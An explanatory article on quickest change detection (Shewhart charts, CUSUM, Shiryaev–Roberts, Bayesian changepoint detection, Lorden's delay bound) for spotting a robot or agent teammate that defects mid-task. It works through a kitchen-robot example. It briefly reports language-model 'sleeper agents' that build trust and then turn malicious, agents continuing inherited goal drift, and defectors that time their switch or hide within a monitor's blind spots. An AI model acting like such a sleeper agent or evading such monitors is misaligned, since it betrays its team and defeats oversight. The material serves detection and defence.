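# Detecting teammates that defect partway through a task

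## What does it mean for a teammate to defect partway through a task?

A teammate defects partway through a task when it has been working with the team and begins to work against it. Detecting the defection means noticing this change from behaviour alone. For example, a robot in a restaurant kitchen might chop, plate and pass dishes to the cook beside it for six hours, then begin to stand in front of the oven and leave plates on the wrong counter. The cook gets no message that anything has changed, and no single act proves it, because a well-meaning robot also blocks the oven now and then. The cook has to judge from a series of actions whether the robot is still working for the kitchen, and do so early enough to save the dinner.

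In *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*, Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) simulate this situation with two robot arms at a 0.6 by 0.4 metre table. One arm moves objects about. The other follows one of four scripts: a Helper makes room and brings the object closer, a Competitor races to grab it, a Blocker gets in between, and a Passive arm barely moves. At a random step between 30 and 100 of a 200-step episode, the second arm switches to another script, and the first arm gets no signal of the change. The researchers also use Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, where a Saboteur plays exactly like a Reliable partner for the first 30 to 50 steps and then stops cooperating.

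### Observer, change point, alarm

An observer watches the teammate and may raise an alarm. At each step n, the observer records the teammate's action xₙ. Before some unknown step ν, called the change point, the actions follow a probability distribution f₀, which describes cooperative behaviour. From ν on, they follow another distribution, f₁. The change may never happen.

The observer raises an alarm at step τ, when it first declares that a change has happened. The decision to raise the alarm at step n may depend only on the actions up to n. If τ comes before ν, the alarm is false. Otherwise, τ − ν is the detection delay. Statisticians describe how often an observer raises false alarms by the mean time to false alarm, γ, which is how long it would run, on average, before an alarm if no change ever happened. γ is also called the average run length.

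An observer can make γ as large as it likes by requiring more evidence before raising an alarm, but it will then take longer to detect a real change. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this tradeoff with one simulated run. A noisy signal has mean 0 until step 500 and mean 0.1 afterwards, a shift far too small to spot by eye. With an alarm threshold of 2, the detector catches the shift 60 steps late. A threshold of 1 would have caught it sooner, but it would already have raised a false alarm at step 112.

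This vocabulary also applies outside robotics. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), the change point is where a language model starts making things up in its output, and the delay is the number of tokens (word fragments) that reach the user before the alarm.

What the observer needs is a measure of how strongly one action speaks for a change. The standard choice is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the action is after the change than before it:

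ℓ(x) = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

A positive value favours "changed", a negative one favours "still cooperative". When the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply, so their log-likelihood ratios add up. After the change the average of ℓ per step is

D = D(f₁‖f₀) = Σ f₁(x) ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ),

with the sum running over all possible actions. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀, or, more plainly, the information per step. Before the change the average is −D(f₀‖f₁), which is negative. Xie and colleagues call this change of sign fundamental for building detectors: accumulated evidence tends to sink while the teammate cooperates and to climb once it has stopped. D is zero only when f₀ and f₁ are the same distribution, so a teammate whose observed actions follow exactly the cooperative distribution gives the observer nothing to accumulate.

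### A task of 500 steps

In a toy model, the kitchen shift lasts 500 steps, and at each step the observer notes only whether the robot's action was helpful. A cooperative robot acts helpfully with probability 0.9 and a defector with probability 0.6, so even the defector is helpful more often than not. These values are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Action | Probability before the change (f₀) | Probability after it (f₁) | Log-likelihood ratio |
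|---|---|---|---|
| helpful | 0.9 | 0.6 | ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.405 |
| unhelpful | 0.1 | 0.4 | ln(0.4/0.1) = +1.386 |

An unhelpful action is four times as probable from a defector as from a cooperative robot. A helpful one is one and a half times as probable from the cooperative robot. It therefore takes between three and four helpful actions to offset a single unhelpful one. Weighting each value by how often it turns up gives the two averages:

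- after the change, 0.6 × (−0.405) + 0.4 × 1.386 = 0.311 per step
- before the change, 0.9 × (−0.405) + 0.1 × 1.386 = −0.226 per step

D is therefore 0.311, a strong signal by the standards of the field. The same formula gives 0.005 for Xie and colleagues' simulated run. A single step is still weak evidence. After the change, the log-likelihood ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.88, nearly three times its mean, so short runs of actions can easily mislead.

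A crude rule can easily raise false alarms about a cooperative robot. Suppose the observer divides the task into blocks of ten steps and raises an alarm at any block with four or more unhelpful actions, where four is the average for a defector. A defector triggers the alarm in about 62% of full blocks, and a cooperative robot in only 1.3%. But the task has fifty blocks, so a perfectly cooperative robot would trigger at least one alarm in about 47% of tasks.

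In the model, the robot behaves the same way whatever is going on around it, but a real teammate's actions depend on the situation. A robot that idles because the oven is already full has not defected. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about deployed chatbots, where the better question may be whether behaviour has changed given everything that came before it. In the kitchen, this would mean using separate values of f₀ and f₁ for each situation, which would make the arithmetic longer but leave the definitions unchanged.

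The model also assumes that the teammate changes abruptly. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts other agents into those that never change, those whose strategy changes by less than some small bound from one step to the next, and those that may change abruptly. Only abrupt change fits a model in which one distribution replaces another at step ν. For a teammate that defects gradually, the change point is at best a convenient approximation.

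### Why a good record misleads

An observer who classifies a teammate as a cooperator or a defector over the whole record can miss a defection that starts partway through. This observer adds up the log-likelihood ratios from step 1 and looks at the total. Suppose the robot cooperates for the first 300 steps of a 500-step shift and then defects. By step 300 the total averages 300 × (−0.226) = −67.9. It then rises by an average of 0.311 per step, so it needs 218 steps to get back to zero, but only 200 remain. At the end of the shift the average total is still about −5.6. An observer who started from even odds would then put the odds that the robot is cooperative at roughly 280 to 1, even though it defected for the last 200 steps.

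Cancelling each cooperative step takes about 0.73 steps of later defection, so if the robot defects after about step 290, the task ends before the average total recovers. A running average does not help much either, because fifty steps into the defection, helpful actions still make up about 86% of the record, compared with 90% before it.

The robot really did help early on, and the observer was right to count those actions as evidence of cooperation at the time. The mistake is to treat them as evidence that the robot is still cooperating. In an ordinary test between two fixed hypotheses, more data can only help on average, but here a longer record of cooperation makes the observer slower to notice that the robot has defected.

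*Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents* (Ravula, Alkoby and Stone, 2019) describes the same problem with teammates that have no ill intent. Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation between agents that have had no chance to agree on a plan. In the paper's test environment, two predators on a grid have to capture the same prey, and a teammate's "type" is the prey it is chasing. The usual method keeps a probability for each type and, at every step, multiplies it by the probability that a teammate of that type would take the latest action. Because these probabilities reflect every action since the start, they often take many steps to catch up when the teammate picks a new target. The two predators may then settle on different prey, and the hunt fails. The paper proposes looking for a change in the teammate's recent behavior and, on finding one, discarding the evidence from before it. This is sensible,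 but the whole difficulty then lies in detecting the change.

An observer that assumes its teammate won't change can also choose poor actions without forming a wrong belief about the teammate's character. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues give the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. A learner works out the best reply to an opponent that betrays three-quarters of the time. The opponent then switches to tit-for-tat, copying the learner's previous move, and the learner's reply is no longer optimal.

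The observer must therefore ask instead whether the behaviour has changed at some step so far, and whether the evidence since that step is strong enough to act on. Change detectors test for this at every step without knowing ν.

### Three histories behind the same change

The word "defect" can refer to two events that can be far apart in time. The objective switch is the moment the teammate's goal changes. The defection is the first moment its behaviour departs from cooperative behaviour. An observer can look for the change point, which is defined only by the observed actions. Quite different histories can lead to the same change point.

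Sometimes a teammate's behaviour changes as soon as its goal does. When the script for Naik and colleagues' robot arms changes from Helper to Blocker, the next movement is a Blocker's. Language-model agents can also take on a new goal during a task, though the change is not always as clear-cut. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes agents told to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a trading simulation. Recent models mostly kept to that goal under pressure, but when given a history in which weaker agents had already drifted from it, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it.

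In other cases the goal changes before the behaviour does, because the old and new goals call for the same actions for a while. A robot that now wants to ruin the dinner still has to fetch the pan. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) defines an exact measure of this overlap. In its example, a passenger enters an airport hall and heads for either the domestic or the international gates. A shortest route to either can begin with the same four steps straight ahead, so an observer may not be able to tell the destination until the passenger turns. The length of the longest such shared beginning is called the layout's worst case distinctiveness, which is 4 here. A passenger who changes destination after the first step may therefore show no sign of it for three more steps.

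Keren and colleagues count from the entrance and assume that the passenger's goal doesn't change. If a teammate switches goals mid-task, the count has to start from where the teammate is at that moment. They also assume that the agent takes an optimal path and that the observer sees every action. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) later extended the measure to agents that act suboptimally, and *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* extended it to settings that the observer sees only in part. All of these measures describe how long an agent's goal may stay hidden when the agent isn't trying to hide it, so they don't limit how long a teammate can deliberately keep cooperating.

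The overlap doesn't have to be exact to make a switch hard to detect. Helper to Competitor was consistently the hardest switch to catch of those Naik and colleagues tested, because both scripts move the arm towards the object along similar paths.

Finally, the teammate may have been hostile all along and only waited to act, so it defects without switching objectives. *DynaTrust* (2026) deals with teams of language-model agents in which such "sleeper agents" behave well in routine work, build up trust, and turn malicious when some trigger appears. The Saboteur in Overcooked is another example, since its type is fixed from the start and it cooperates only during its warm-up period.

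Suppose three kitchen robots all defect at step 300. One robot's goal changed at that step, another's changed at step 220, and the third was hostile from the beginning. If each robot acts helpfully with probability 0.9 before step 300 and 0.6 from then on, their records have the same distribution, so no calculation on those records can distinguish them.

Whether the robot's goal changed or it was waiting to defect all along hardly matters for raising the alarm, but it does matter for what the observer does next. A robot whose goal has only just changed was sincere for 299 steps, and a repair may restore its original goal. If the robot was waiting, its good record was part of the plan, and another 299 good steps after a repair would offer little reassurance. *DynaTrust* objects to defences that permanently block a flagged agent, and it includes a way to regain trust. The argument for letting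 an agent regain trust seems stronger if it drifted or was wrongly accused than if it was waiting to defect. A waiting teammate can also choose when to defect, so the change point may fall where it does the most damage.

Defection and change points can also occur separately. If the observer records only "helpful" or "unhelpful", a robot can defect by keeping to one unhelpful action in ten and making that one far more harmful, and the record will contain no change point. If the restaurant brings in a new menu and a loyal robot fumbles for an hour, the record will contain a change point even though the robot hasn't defected. For language models, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* lists several such innocent causes, including a shift in what users ask and an update to the documents that the system searches. An alarm gives the observer a reason to look more closely,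 but the observer still has to find the cause.

Detection delay is also measured from the change point, not from the objective switch. For the robot whose goal changed at step 220, the change point is step 300, so an alarm at step 310 has a delay of 10 steps, even though the robot has had its new goal for 90 steps.

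## How do change detectors work?

To detect a change at an unknown step, an observer updates a running number after every action and raises an alarm when that number gets too high. The standard procedures differ in how much of the past goes into the number and in what the observer has to know beforehand. Most date from the 1930s to the 1970s. Much recent research deals with cases where nobody can specify in advance how a defector will behave.

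### Judging each action on its own

The simplest procedure is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised for factory quality control. The observer fixes limits in advance and raises an alarm the first time an observation, or some function of it, falls outside them. Each decision depends only on the current observation. The observer has to know what cooperative behaviour looks like to set the limits, but doesn't need a model of defection.

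In the kitchen example an action is either helpful or unhelpful, so the only usable rule is to raise an alarm at the first unhelpful one. On average, a defector triggers it after two and a half actions and a cooperative robot after ten. A better chart uses the ten-step blocks described earlier and counts the unhelpful actions in each. With the limit at four, a cooperative robot causes a false alarm about once in 780 steps. But each block is judged separately, so a robot could end one block with three unhelpful actions and start the next with three more without reaching the limit in either. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, point out that ignoring earlier data can make small changes very slow to detect.

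A Shewhart chart works best when one action is sufficient evidence of defection. For example, a single observation is enough if the observer records exactly what the robot did and the robot poured bleach into the soup, which a cooperative robot would almost never do.

### CUSUM

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed accumulating the evidence instead. His procedure is called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". Starting from W₀ = 0, the observer adds the log-likelihood ratio of each new action and goes back to zero whenever the result is negative:

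Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ))

The detector raises an alarm at the first step where Wₙ reaches a threshold h. The observer has to know both f₀ and f₁, and the basic version assumes that the actions are independent. The detector needs no assumption about when the change will happen or how likely it is.

Setting h = ln γ guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least γ. If the observer in the kitchen uses h = ln 10,000 = 9.21, a cooperative robot would work for at least 10,000 steps on average, or twenty shifts, before a false alarm.

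The table shows fifteen actions around a change at step 300. W is zero after step 295. The last column is the sum of all log-likelihood ratios since step 1. It starts from −66.8, the average total for a robot that has cooperated for 295 steps.

| Step | Action | Log-likelihood ratio | W | Plain total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 296 | helpful | −0.405 | 0 | −67.2 |
| 297 | unhelpful | +1.386 | 1.39 | −65.8 |
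| 298 | helpful | −0.405 | 0.98 | −66.2 |
| 299 | helpful | −0.405 | 0.58 | −66.6 |
| 300 (change point) | helpful | −0.405 | 0.17 | −67.0 |
| 301 | unhelpful | +1.386 | 1.56 | −65.6 |
| 302 | helpful | −0.405 | 1.15 | −66.0 |
| 303 | unhelpful | +1.386 | 2.54 | −64.6 |
| 304 | helpful | −0.405 | 2.13 | −65.0 |
| 305 | helpful | −0.405 | 1.73 | −65.4 |
| 306 | unhelpful | +1.386 | 3.11 | −64.0 |
| 307 | unhelpful | +1.386 | 4.50 | −62.7 |
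| 308 | helpful | −0.405 | 4.09 | −63.1 |
| 309 | helpful | −0.405 | 3.69 | −63.5 |
| 310 | unhelpful | +1.386 | 5.07 | −62.1 |

Five of the eleven actions from step 300 on are unhelpful, close to the 40% expected of a defector. After all eleven, W is 5.07, too low to raise an alarm. Three more unhelpful actions in a row would take it to 9.23 and raise the alarm at step 313. At the average rate of 0.311 per step, W would need about 13 more steps to reach the alarm level.

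The plain total contains the same evidence, but it starts so low that, as in the earlier example, on average it won't get back to zero before the shift ends. The difference comes entirely from the reset, which keeps W from falling below zero however long the robot cooperates. When the robot does something helpful at step 296, W is already at zero and stays there, while the plain total falls by another 0.405.

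The CUSUM statistic W also equals the plain total minus its lowest value so far. At step 310 the total is −62.1 and its lowest value was −67.2, at step 296, so the difference is W, up to rounding. Equivalently, W is the largest sum of log-likelihood ratios over any stretch of actions that ends at the current step. Here the stretch with the largest sum begins at step 297, so using its start to estimate the change point would give an answer three steps too early, because of one innocent slip.

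When W starts at 0, the observer needs to see at least seven unhelpful actions before it raises an alarm. Six add up to 6 × 1.386 = 8.32, which is below the threshold of 9.21, and seven add up to 9.70. Seven exceed the threshold by 0.49, so they are still enough if one helpful action falls among them, but not if two do. A defector takes seven unhelpful actions in a row with probability 0.4⁷, or about 0.16%, so the alarm usually comes much later. If six unhelpful actions are enough to ruin the dinner, a robot that starts at W = 0 can ruin it before this observer raises an alarm.

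### Probabilities and sums over every starting step

CUSUM uses only the single most favourable starting step. In the 1960s Albert Shiryaev took a Bayesian approach, in which the observer computes pₙ, the probability that the change has already happened given all the actions so far. This requires a hazard rate ρ, the assumed probability that a still cooperative teammate switches at the next step. At each step the observer allows for a possible switch and then applies Bayes' rule:

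p̃ = pₙ₋₁ + (1 − pₙ₋₁)ρ

pₙ = p̃L / (p̃L + 1 − p̃)

Here L is the likelihood ratio f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ), which is 4 for an unhelpful action and 2/3 for a helpful one.

If the hazard rate ρ is 1/500, pₙ falls to about 0.4% during a long run of helpful actions and stays there, because each step adds a small probability that the robot has just switched. This floor limits how much past cooperation can offset later signs of defection, much as the reset does in CUSUM. If pₙ starts at that floor before the fifteen actions in the table, it is 1% at step 300, 52% at step 307 and 66% at step 310. An observer who raises an alarm only when pₙ reaches 99% has at most a 1% probability of a false alarm, provided that f₀, f₁ and ρ are all correct.

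The hazard rate is the hardest of these to justify. An observer could estimate it from how often earlier robots went wrong, but a constant rate implies that the switch is equally likely at every step, which poorly describes a teammate that waits for the most damaging moment.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure does without the hazard rate. Its statistic is the sum, over every possible starting step, of the likelihood ratio of all the actions since then. The observer doesn't have to store those steps, because the sum has a recursion of its own:

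Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁)L, with R₀ = 0

The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, R, is the limit of Shiryaev's odds of a change divided by ρ, as ρ goes to zero. In a long run of helpful actions, R settles at 2. The fifteen actions then raise it to 964. The single best starting step contributes a likelihood ratio of 160 to that total, and CUSUM uses only that step.

The recursion also shows how the threshold controls false alarms. While the robot cooperates, L averages 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1, so R grows by an average of one per step. An observer who raises the alarm when R reaches 10,000 therefore goes at least 10,000 steps, on average, before a false alarm.

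Early false alarms can still be common when the mean is 10,000 steps. A procedure that raised a false alarm at step 1 in half of all tasks and at step 19,999 in the other half would have that mean. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that a large family of statistics, the e-detectors, rules this out. An e-detector is a non-negative statistic whose average, whenever the observer decides to stop, is at most the average number of steps so far. If the observer raises the alarm when an e-detector reaches 10,000, the probability of a false alarm by step t is at most t/10,000, or 5% for the 500-step shift. Shiryaev–Roberts is an e-detector. CUSUM with h = ln 10,000 has the same guarantee, because its maximum over starting steps can't reach 10,000 before the Shiryaev–Roberts sum does.

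Which of the three detectors is fastest depends on when the change comes. Halme and Koivunen simulated them with the same mean time to false alarm. CUSUM had the shortest delay in the worst case, when the change came at the first step, but Shiryaev–Roberts and Shiryaev's procedure detected many later changes faster.

### Bayesian online changepoint detection

All the procedures covered since Shewhart's need f₁, a description of how the defector will behave. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) lets the observer learn f₁ during the task. The observer keeps a probability distribution over the run length r, the number of steps since the last change. For each possible run length, the observer also keeps a summary of the actions within that run. In the kitchen example, the summary is the number of helpful actions and the number of unhelpful ones.

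When a new action arrives, the observer asks how probable it was given each run's own record. Call this π⁽ʳ⁾. Each run then either continues or ends, with hazard rate H:

- the run continues: P(rₙ = r + 1) ∝ P(rₙ₋₁ = r) · π⁽ʳ⁾ · (1 − H)
- the run ends: P(rₙ = 0) ∝ Σ P(rₙ₋₁ = r) · π⁽ʳ⁾ · H, with the sum running over all r

Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the observer begins by treating every rate of helping as equally plausible. After 299 steps with 30 unhelpful actions, the probability that the next action is unhelpful is 31/301, or about 10%, if the long run continues, and 50% if a new run has just begun. One unhelpful action therefore multiplies the odds of the new run against the old one by nearly five. If unhelpful actions keep coming, probability moves from long run lengths to short ones.

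In one of Adams and MacKay's tests, on 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, the estimated run length dropped to zero where the average reading jumped. The method assumes that observations within a run are independent draws from one distribution, and that each run's distribution is independent of the others.

Under that second assumption, the detector can't use the observer's expectation that a defector will become less helpful, so the run length also drops when a clumsy robot improves. The observer also has to choose a rule for turning the output into an alarm, such as raising one when runs of under 50 steps hold 90% of the probability, and then find out, usually by simulation, how often a cooperative robot would trigger it.

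### When the observer doesn't know how a defector behaves

CUSUM can also do without a known f₁. Suppose the observer knows that a cooperative robot is unhelpful 10% of the time but has no figure for a defector. One option is the generalized likelihood ratio, which tries every possible rate θ along with every starting step k and keeps the largest result:

Gₙ = max over k and θ of Σ ln( f_θ(xⱼ) / f₀(xⱼ) ), summed from j = k to n

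The other option is a mixture, where the observer averages the likelihood ratio over the possible rates, weighting each rate by how plausible it seemed beforehand.

Steps 301 to 310 in the table, which contain five helpful and five unhelpful actions, show the difference. An observer who knew that the defector's rate was 40% would calculate that this record is 135 times as probable after a change as before it. The generalized likelihood ratio uses the best-fitting rate, 50%, which gives 165. A mixture that weights all rates from 0 to 100% equally gives 61. The generalized likelihood ratio is too high because its rate is fitted partly to noise, so it needs a higher threshold for the same rate of false alarms. The mixture is lower because much of its weight went to rates that fit badly.

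If there are only a few alternatives, the observer can run one CUSUM for each and raise an alarm when any of them reaches its threshold. For the robot arms of Naik and colleagues, a Helper could turn into a Competitor, a Blocker or a Passive arm, so three CUSUMs would be enough. Halme and Koivunen share out the false alarms among the alternatives by raising each threshold by the logarithm of one over that alternative's weight. With equal weights, this adds ln 3 ≈ 1.10 to each threshold, bringing it to 10.31. The CUSUM that reaches its threshold also suggests which script the arm has switched to.

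When the rate could be anywhere in a continuous range, there is usually no simple recursion, and the observer has to recheck every possible starting step. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, note that the CUSUM recursion also generally fails for dependent data, which here means actions that depend on one another. The recursion works as long as an action's log-likelihood ratio is the same for every assumed change point. It fails if, for example, a defector's behaviour at step 310 depends on how long it has been defecting.

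Tze Leung Lai's 1998 answer was to consider only starting steps within the last m steps. A threshold of ln(2m/α) keeps the probability of a false alarm within any stretch of m steps at or below α. With m = 50 and α = 1%, the threshold is again ln 10,000 = 9.21. But to reach 9.21 within 50 steps, the evidence must grow by about 0.18 per step, so a defector that deviates only slightly may never trigger an alarm.

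Another kind of window keeps the recursion by estimating the defector's behaviour from the last w actions and using the estimate in place of f₁ in the CUSUM formula. But Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *Quickest change detection with unknown parameters*, call the window size an irreducible delay, because the estimate is poor until the window has filled with post-change data. Their motivating example is a kitchen robot that has to notice when the cook moves on to a new task. They calculate how long the best detector with full knowledge would need, then learn the new behaviour from roughly that many recent observations and the previous behaviour from older observations. The weights shift gradually from one set to the other. They tested this on synthetic data and report that the basic version does poorly at extreme false-alarm rate settings.

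Their method also estimates f₀, which matters because observers rarely have an exact description of cooperation either. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) uses generalized versions of both CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts for this case. *Sequential Change Detection under Markov Setup with Unknown Pre-change and Post-change Distributions* (2025) estimates f₀ from the observed frequencies and replaces f₁ with a universal code, a compression method that needs no model of its input. The length of the compressed message indicates how probable the data are.

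A long record of cooperation helps the observer learn what is normal for this particular robot. But if the robot defects early or gradually, the observer can come to treat that behavior as normal too.

### When there is no likelihood to compute

Sometimes the observer can't calculate f₀(x) or f₁(x) at all. With camera images or the joint angles of a robot arm, a neural network may capture the shape of the distribution but not its scale, so the probabilities don't add up to one and nobody can afford to compute the correction. Chen, Moushegian and colleagues (2025), in *Score-Based Quickest Change Detection and Fault Identification for Multi-Stream Signals*, use a quantity in which the scale cancels out. The Hyvärinen score of an observation x under a distribution q depends only on the slope and curvature of ln q at x:

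S(x, q) = ½‖∇ ln q(x)‖² + Δ ln q(x)

A distribution that fits the data well has a low score on average. The observer therefore runs CUSUM with λ(S(x, f₀) − S(x, f₁)) in place of the log-likelihood ratio. The observer sets λ so that the exponential of this term averages one before the change, as the likelihood ratio does. The threshold ln γ then gives the same guarantee against false alarms. Chen and colleagues apply the method to several video streams at once and identify the stream that changed. This version requires smooth densities, so it can't handle a record in which each entry is either "helpful" or "unhelpful".

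Other methods do not model the distributions at all. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) computes its evidence from a classifier and sums it over starting steps, as Shiryaev–Roberts does, again with a guaranteed mean time to false alarm. Ramdas's results also cover such methods. These results do not require independent observations or a single f₀, so an observer could allow for a whole class of cooperative robots, some clumsier than others. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so an e-detector that stayed at zero forever would satisfy it without detecting anything.

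If the observer has only an approximate log-likelihood ratio, the choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts seems to matter little. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) used the same approximation in both detectors and compared each one's delay with the delay it would have had using the exact ratio. The two detectors' efficiencies, measured this way, never differed by more than 0.047.

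### Computing cost

In the table, n is the number of steps so far.

| Procedure | What the observer has to know or assume | What it stores | Work per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | f₀ | nothing | constant |
| CUSUM | f₀, f₁ | one number | constant |
| Shiryaev | f₀, f₁, hazard rate | one number | constant |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | f₀, f₁ | one number | constant |
| Bayesian online changepoint detection | prior over behaviours, hazard rate | a probability and a summary for each run length | grows with n |
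| One CUSUM per alternative | f₀, list of K alternatives | K numbers | K updates |
| Generalized likelihood ratio, direct | family of possible behaviours | whole record | grows with n |
| Generalized likelihood ratio, pruned | family of possible behaviours | about log n starting steps | about log n |
| Window-limited CUSUM | f₀, f₁ or a mixture | last m actions | m starting steps |
| Score-based CUSUM | slope and curvature of ln f₀ and ln f₁ | one number | constant, plus two score evaluations |

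For a single kitchen robot, the direct generalized likelihood ratio evaluates about 125,000 starting steps over the whole 500-step shift, which takes a computer almost no time because each one only involves counting. The computation becomes slow when the observer watches many teammates for a long time, or when every likelihood requires working out what a teammate with a given goal would do.

*Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (Romano, Eckley and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of starting steps to check without approximating. In the kitchen, the observer would plot the running count of unhelpful actions against the step number and stretch a rubber band around the points. A starting step strictly inside the band can never give the largest likelihood ratio, whatever the rates before and after the change, so the observer can delete it. *A Constant-per-Iteration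 Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Ward, Romano and Eckley, 2023) shows that the same pruning works for many other kinds of data and leaves about log n candidates after n steps. *focus and focus-cpt* (Romano, Ward and colleagues, 2026) provides the method as software for R and Python. The package handles yes/no data such as the kitchen record, and includes a nonparametric detector for measurements that fit no standard distribution.

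Bayesian online changepoint detection has a similar problem, because each step adds one more possible run length. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least probable run lengths once their combined probability is below a threshold such as 0.0001. The average computation per step then depends on the typical run length, not the length of the whole record. This saves less when a teammate cooperates for most of the task, because the typical run is then long. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) describes a method that keeps only one run length, which either grows by one or returns to zero at each step. This makes the computation per step constant, but an observer who resets by mistake has no other run length to use instead.

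## How soon can a defection be detected?

In 1971, Gary Lorden, a statistician at Caltech, showed that for a given large mean time to false alarm γ, the shortest average delay any detector can achieve is about ln γ / D steps. In the kitchen example, with γ = 10,000, this is about 30 steps.

The result depends on what "average delay" means, because the delay varies with the step at which the robot defects and what it did just before.

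### Three ways to measure the delay

No detector is fastest for every change point. An observer who lowers the alarm threshold between steps 300 and 320 will quickly detect a defection at step 300, but has to raise the threshold at other steps to keep the same γ. Statisticians therefore compare detectors by one of three criteria. Below, E_ν is the average when the change happens at step ν, and (τ − ν)⁺ is the delay, with a false alarm counted as zero.

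- Lorden's criterion takes the worst change point and the worst history before it: the maximum, over ν and over all possible earlier actions, of E_ν[(τ − ν)⁺ | earlier actions].
- Moshe Pollak's criterion, from 1985, takes the worst change point but averages over the histories that have not yet caused an alarm: the maximum over ν of E_ν[τ − ν | τ ≥ ν].
- The Bayesian criterion treats ν as random, with a known hazard rate ρ, and takes the average delay E[τ − ν | τ ≥ ν]. It limits the probability of a false alarm, P(τ < ν), to at most α, instead of setting γ.

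The ten-step blocks from earlier show how much the actions before a defection can affect detection. Suppose the observer raises an alarm at the fourth unhelpful action in a block, and the robot defects after the sixth action. In Lorden's worst case, all six were helpful, so the block catches the defector only if the remaining four actions are all unhelpful, which has a probability of 2.6%. Pollak's criterion averages over what six cooperative actions usually contain, which raises the probability to 14%.

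*Sequential change detection revisited* (Moustakides, 2008) shows that, for any given detector, the Bayesian delay is never longer than Pollak's, which is never longer than Lorden's. Xie and colleagues call Lorden's measure pessimistic for this reason.

### Why the limit is ln γ / D

Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, retrace Lorden's argument that a detector can achieve this delay. The argument starts with a test that adds up log-likelihood ratios from one fixed step and stops when the total reaches ln γ. If the robot stays cooperative, the probability that the test ever stops is at most 1/γ. If the robot is defecting, the total rises by D per step on average, so the test takes about ln γ / D steps.

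The observer doesn't know when to start the test, so in Lorden's method it starts a new copy at every step and raises an alarm when any copy stops. Lorden proved that the mean time to false alarm is then at least γ, and that the average delay is no longer than that of a single test started at the change point. Together, these tests are CUSUM, because W reaches the threshold exactly when the total from some starting step does.

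Proving that no detector can do better is harder, but the kitchen example illustrates why. Fifteen typical steps of defection supply about 15 × 0.311 = 4.7 units of evidence, so such a record is only about 107 times as probable from a defector as from a cooperative robot. An observer who reliably raised an alarm on such records would also raise one on roughly 1 in 107 stretches of fifteen cooperative steps. Even if the observer checked only separate fifteen-step blocks, that would mean a false alarm about every 1,600 steps, far too often for γ = 10,000. The ratio reaches 10,000 only after about 30 steps.

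Lorden's result was asymptotic: CUSUM's delay, divided by the best possible delay, approaches one as γ grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion for every γ, provided that the observer sets the threshold so that the mean time to false alarm is exactly γ. (Strictly, this holds for a slightly modified CUSUM, which resets a negative total just before adding the next action instead of just after.)

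Moustakides's 2008 paper gives the same kind of proof for a signal observed continuously. A detector's worst-case delay is at least as long as any weighted average of its delays. Moustakides puts all the weight on histories that leave the CUSUM statistic at zero, and shows that no detector with the same γ has a shorter average delay over them than CUSUM. CUSUM's expected delay is the same after each of these histories and equals its worst-case delay, so no detector with the same γ can have a shorter worst-case delay.

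Pollak's criterion leads to the same lower bound on delay, ln γ / D. Tze Leung Lai proved this bound in 1998, and both CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts attain it asymptotically. Exact solutions are much rarer under this criterion, but Bartroff and Tartakovsky mention one for a specific model. It uses a Shiryaev–Roberts procedure that starts from a specially chosen value instead of zero.

### Thirty steps in the kitchen

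For the robot that becomes unhelpful 40% of the time, the calculation is

ln 10,000 / 0.311 = 9.21 / 0.311 ≈ 30 steps.

The table shows how this changes with γ and with the defector's behaviour. The cooperative robot is unhelpful 10% of the time throughout.

| Defector's rate of unhelpful actions | D | γ = 1,000 | γ = 10,000 | γ = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.044 | 156 steps | 207 steps | 259 steps |
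| 30% | 0.154 | 45 steps | 60 steps | 75 steps |
| 40% | 0.311 | 22 steps | 30 steps | 37 steps |
| 60% | 0.751 | 9 steps | 12 steps | 15 steps |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only 2.30/D steps, or about seven for the 40% defector. The defector's behaviour affects the delay much more. At a rate of 20% instead of 40%, detection takes seven times as long, which is two-fifths of the 500-step shift.

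The formula is asymptotic, so it needs checking at realistic values of γ. In the kitchen model, a CUSUM with h = 9.21 takes an average of about 29 actions to raise an alarm after the robot defects, if W is zero at that point. This is close to the estimate of 30 for the observer described earlier. However, that observer's threshold is higher than γ = 10,000 requires. Its mean time to false alarm is about 90,000 steps, partly because the last action usually carries W some way past the threshold. A threshold of about 7.0 would be enough, and the alarm would then take about 22 actions. Since CUSUM is exactly optimal, no detector with that γ can do better than about 22 in the worst case.

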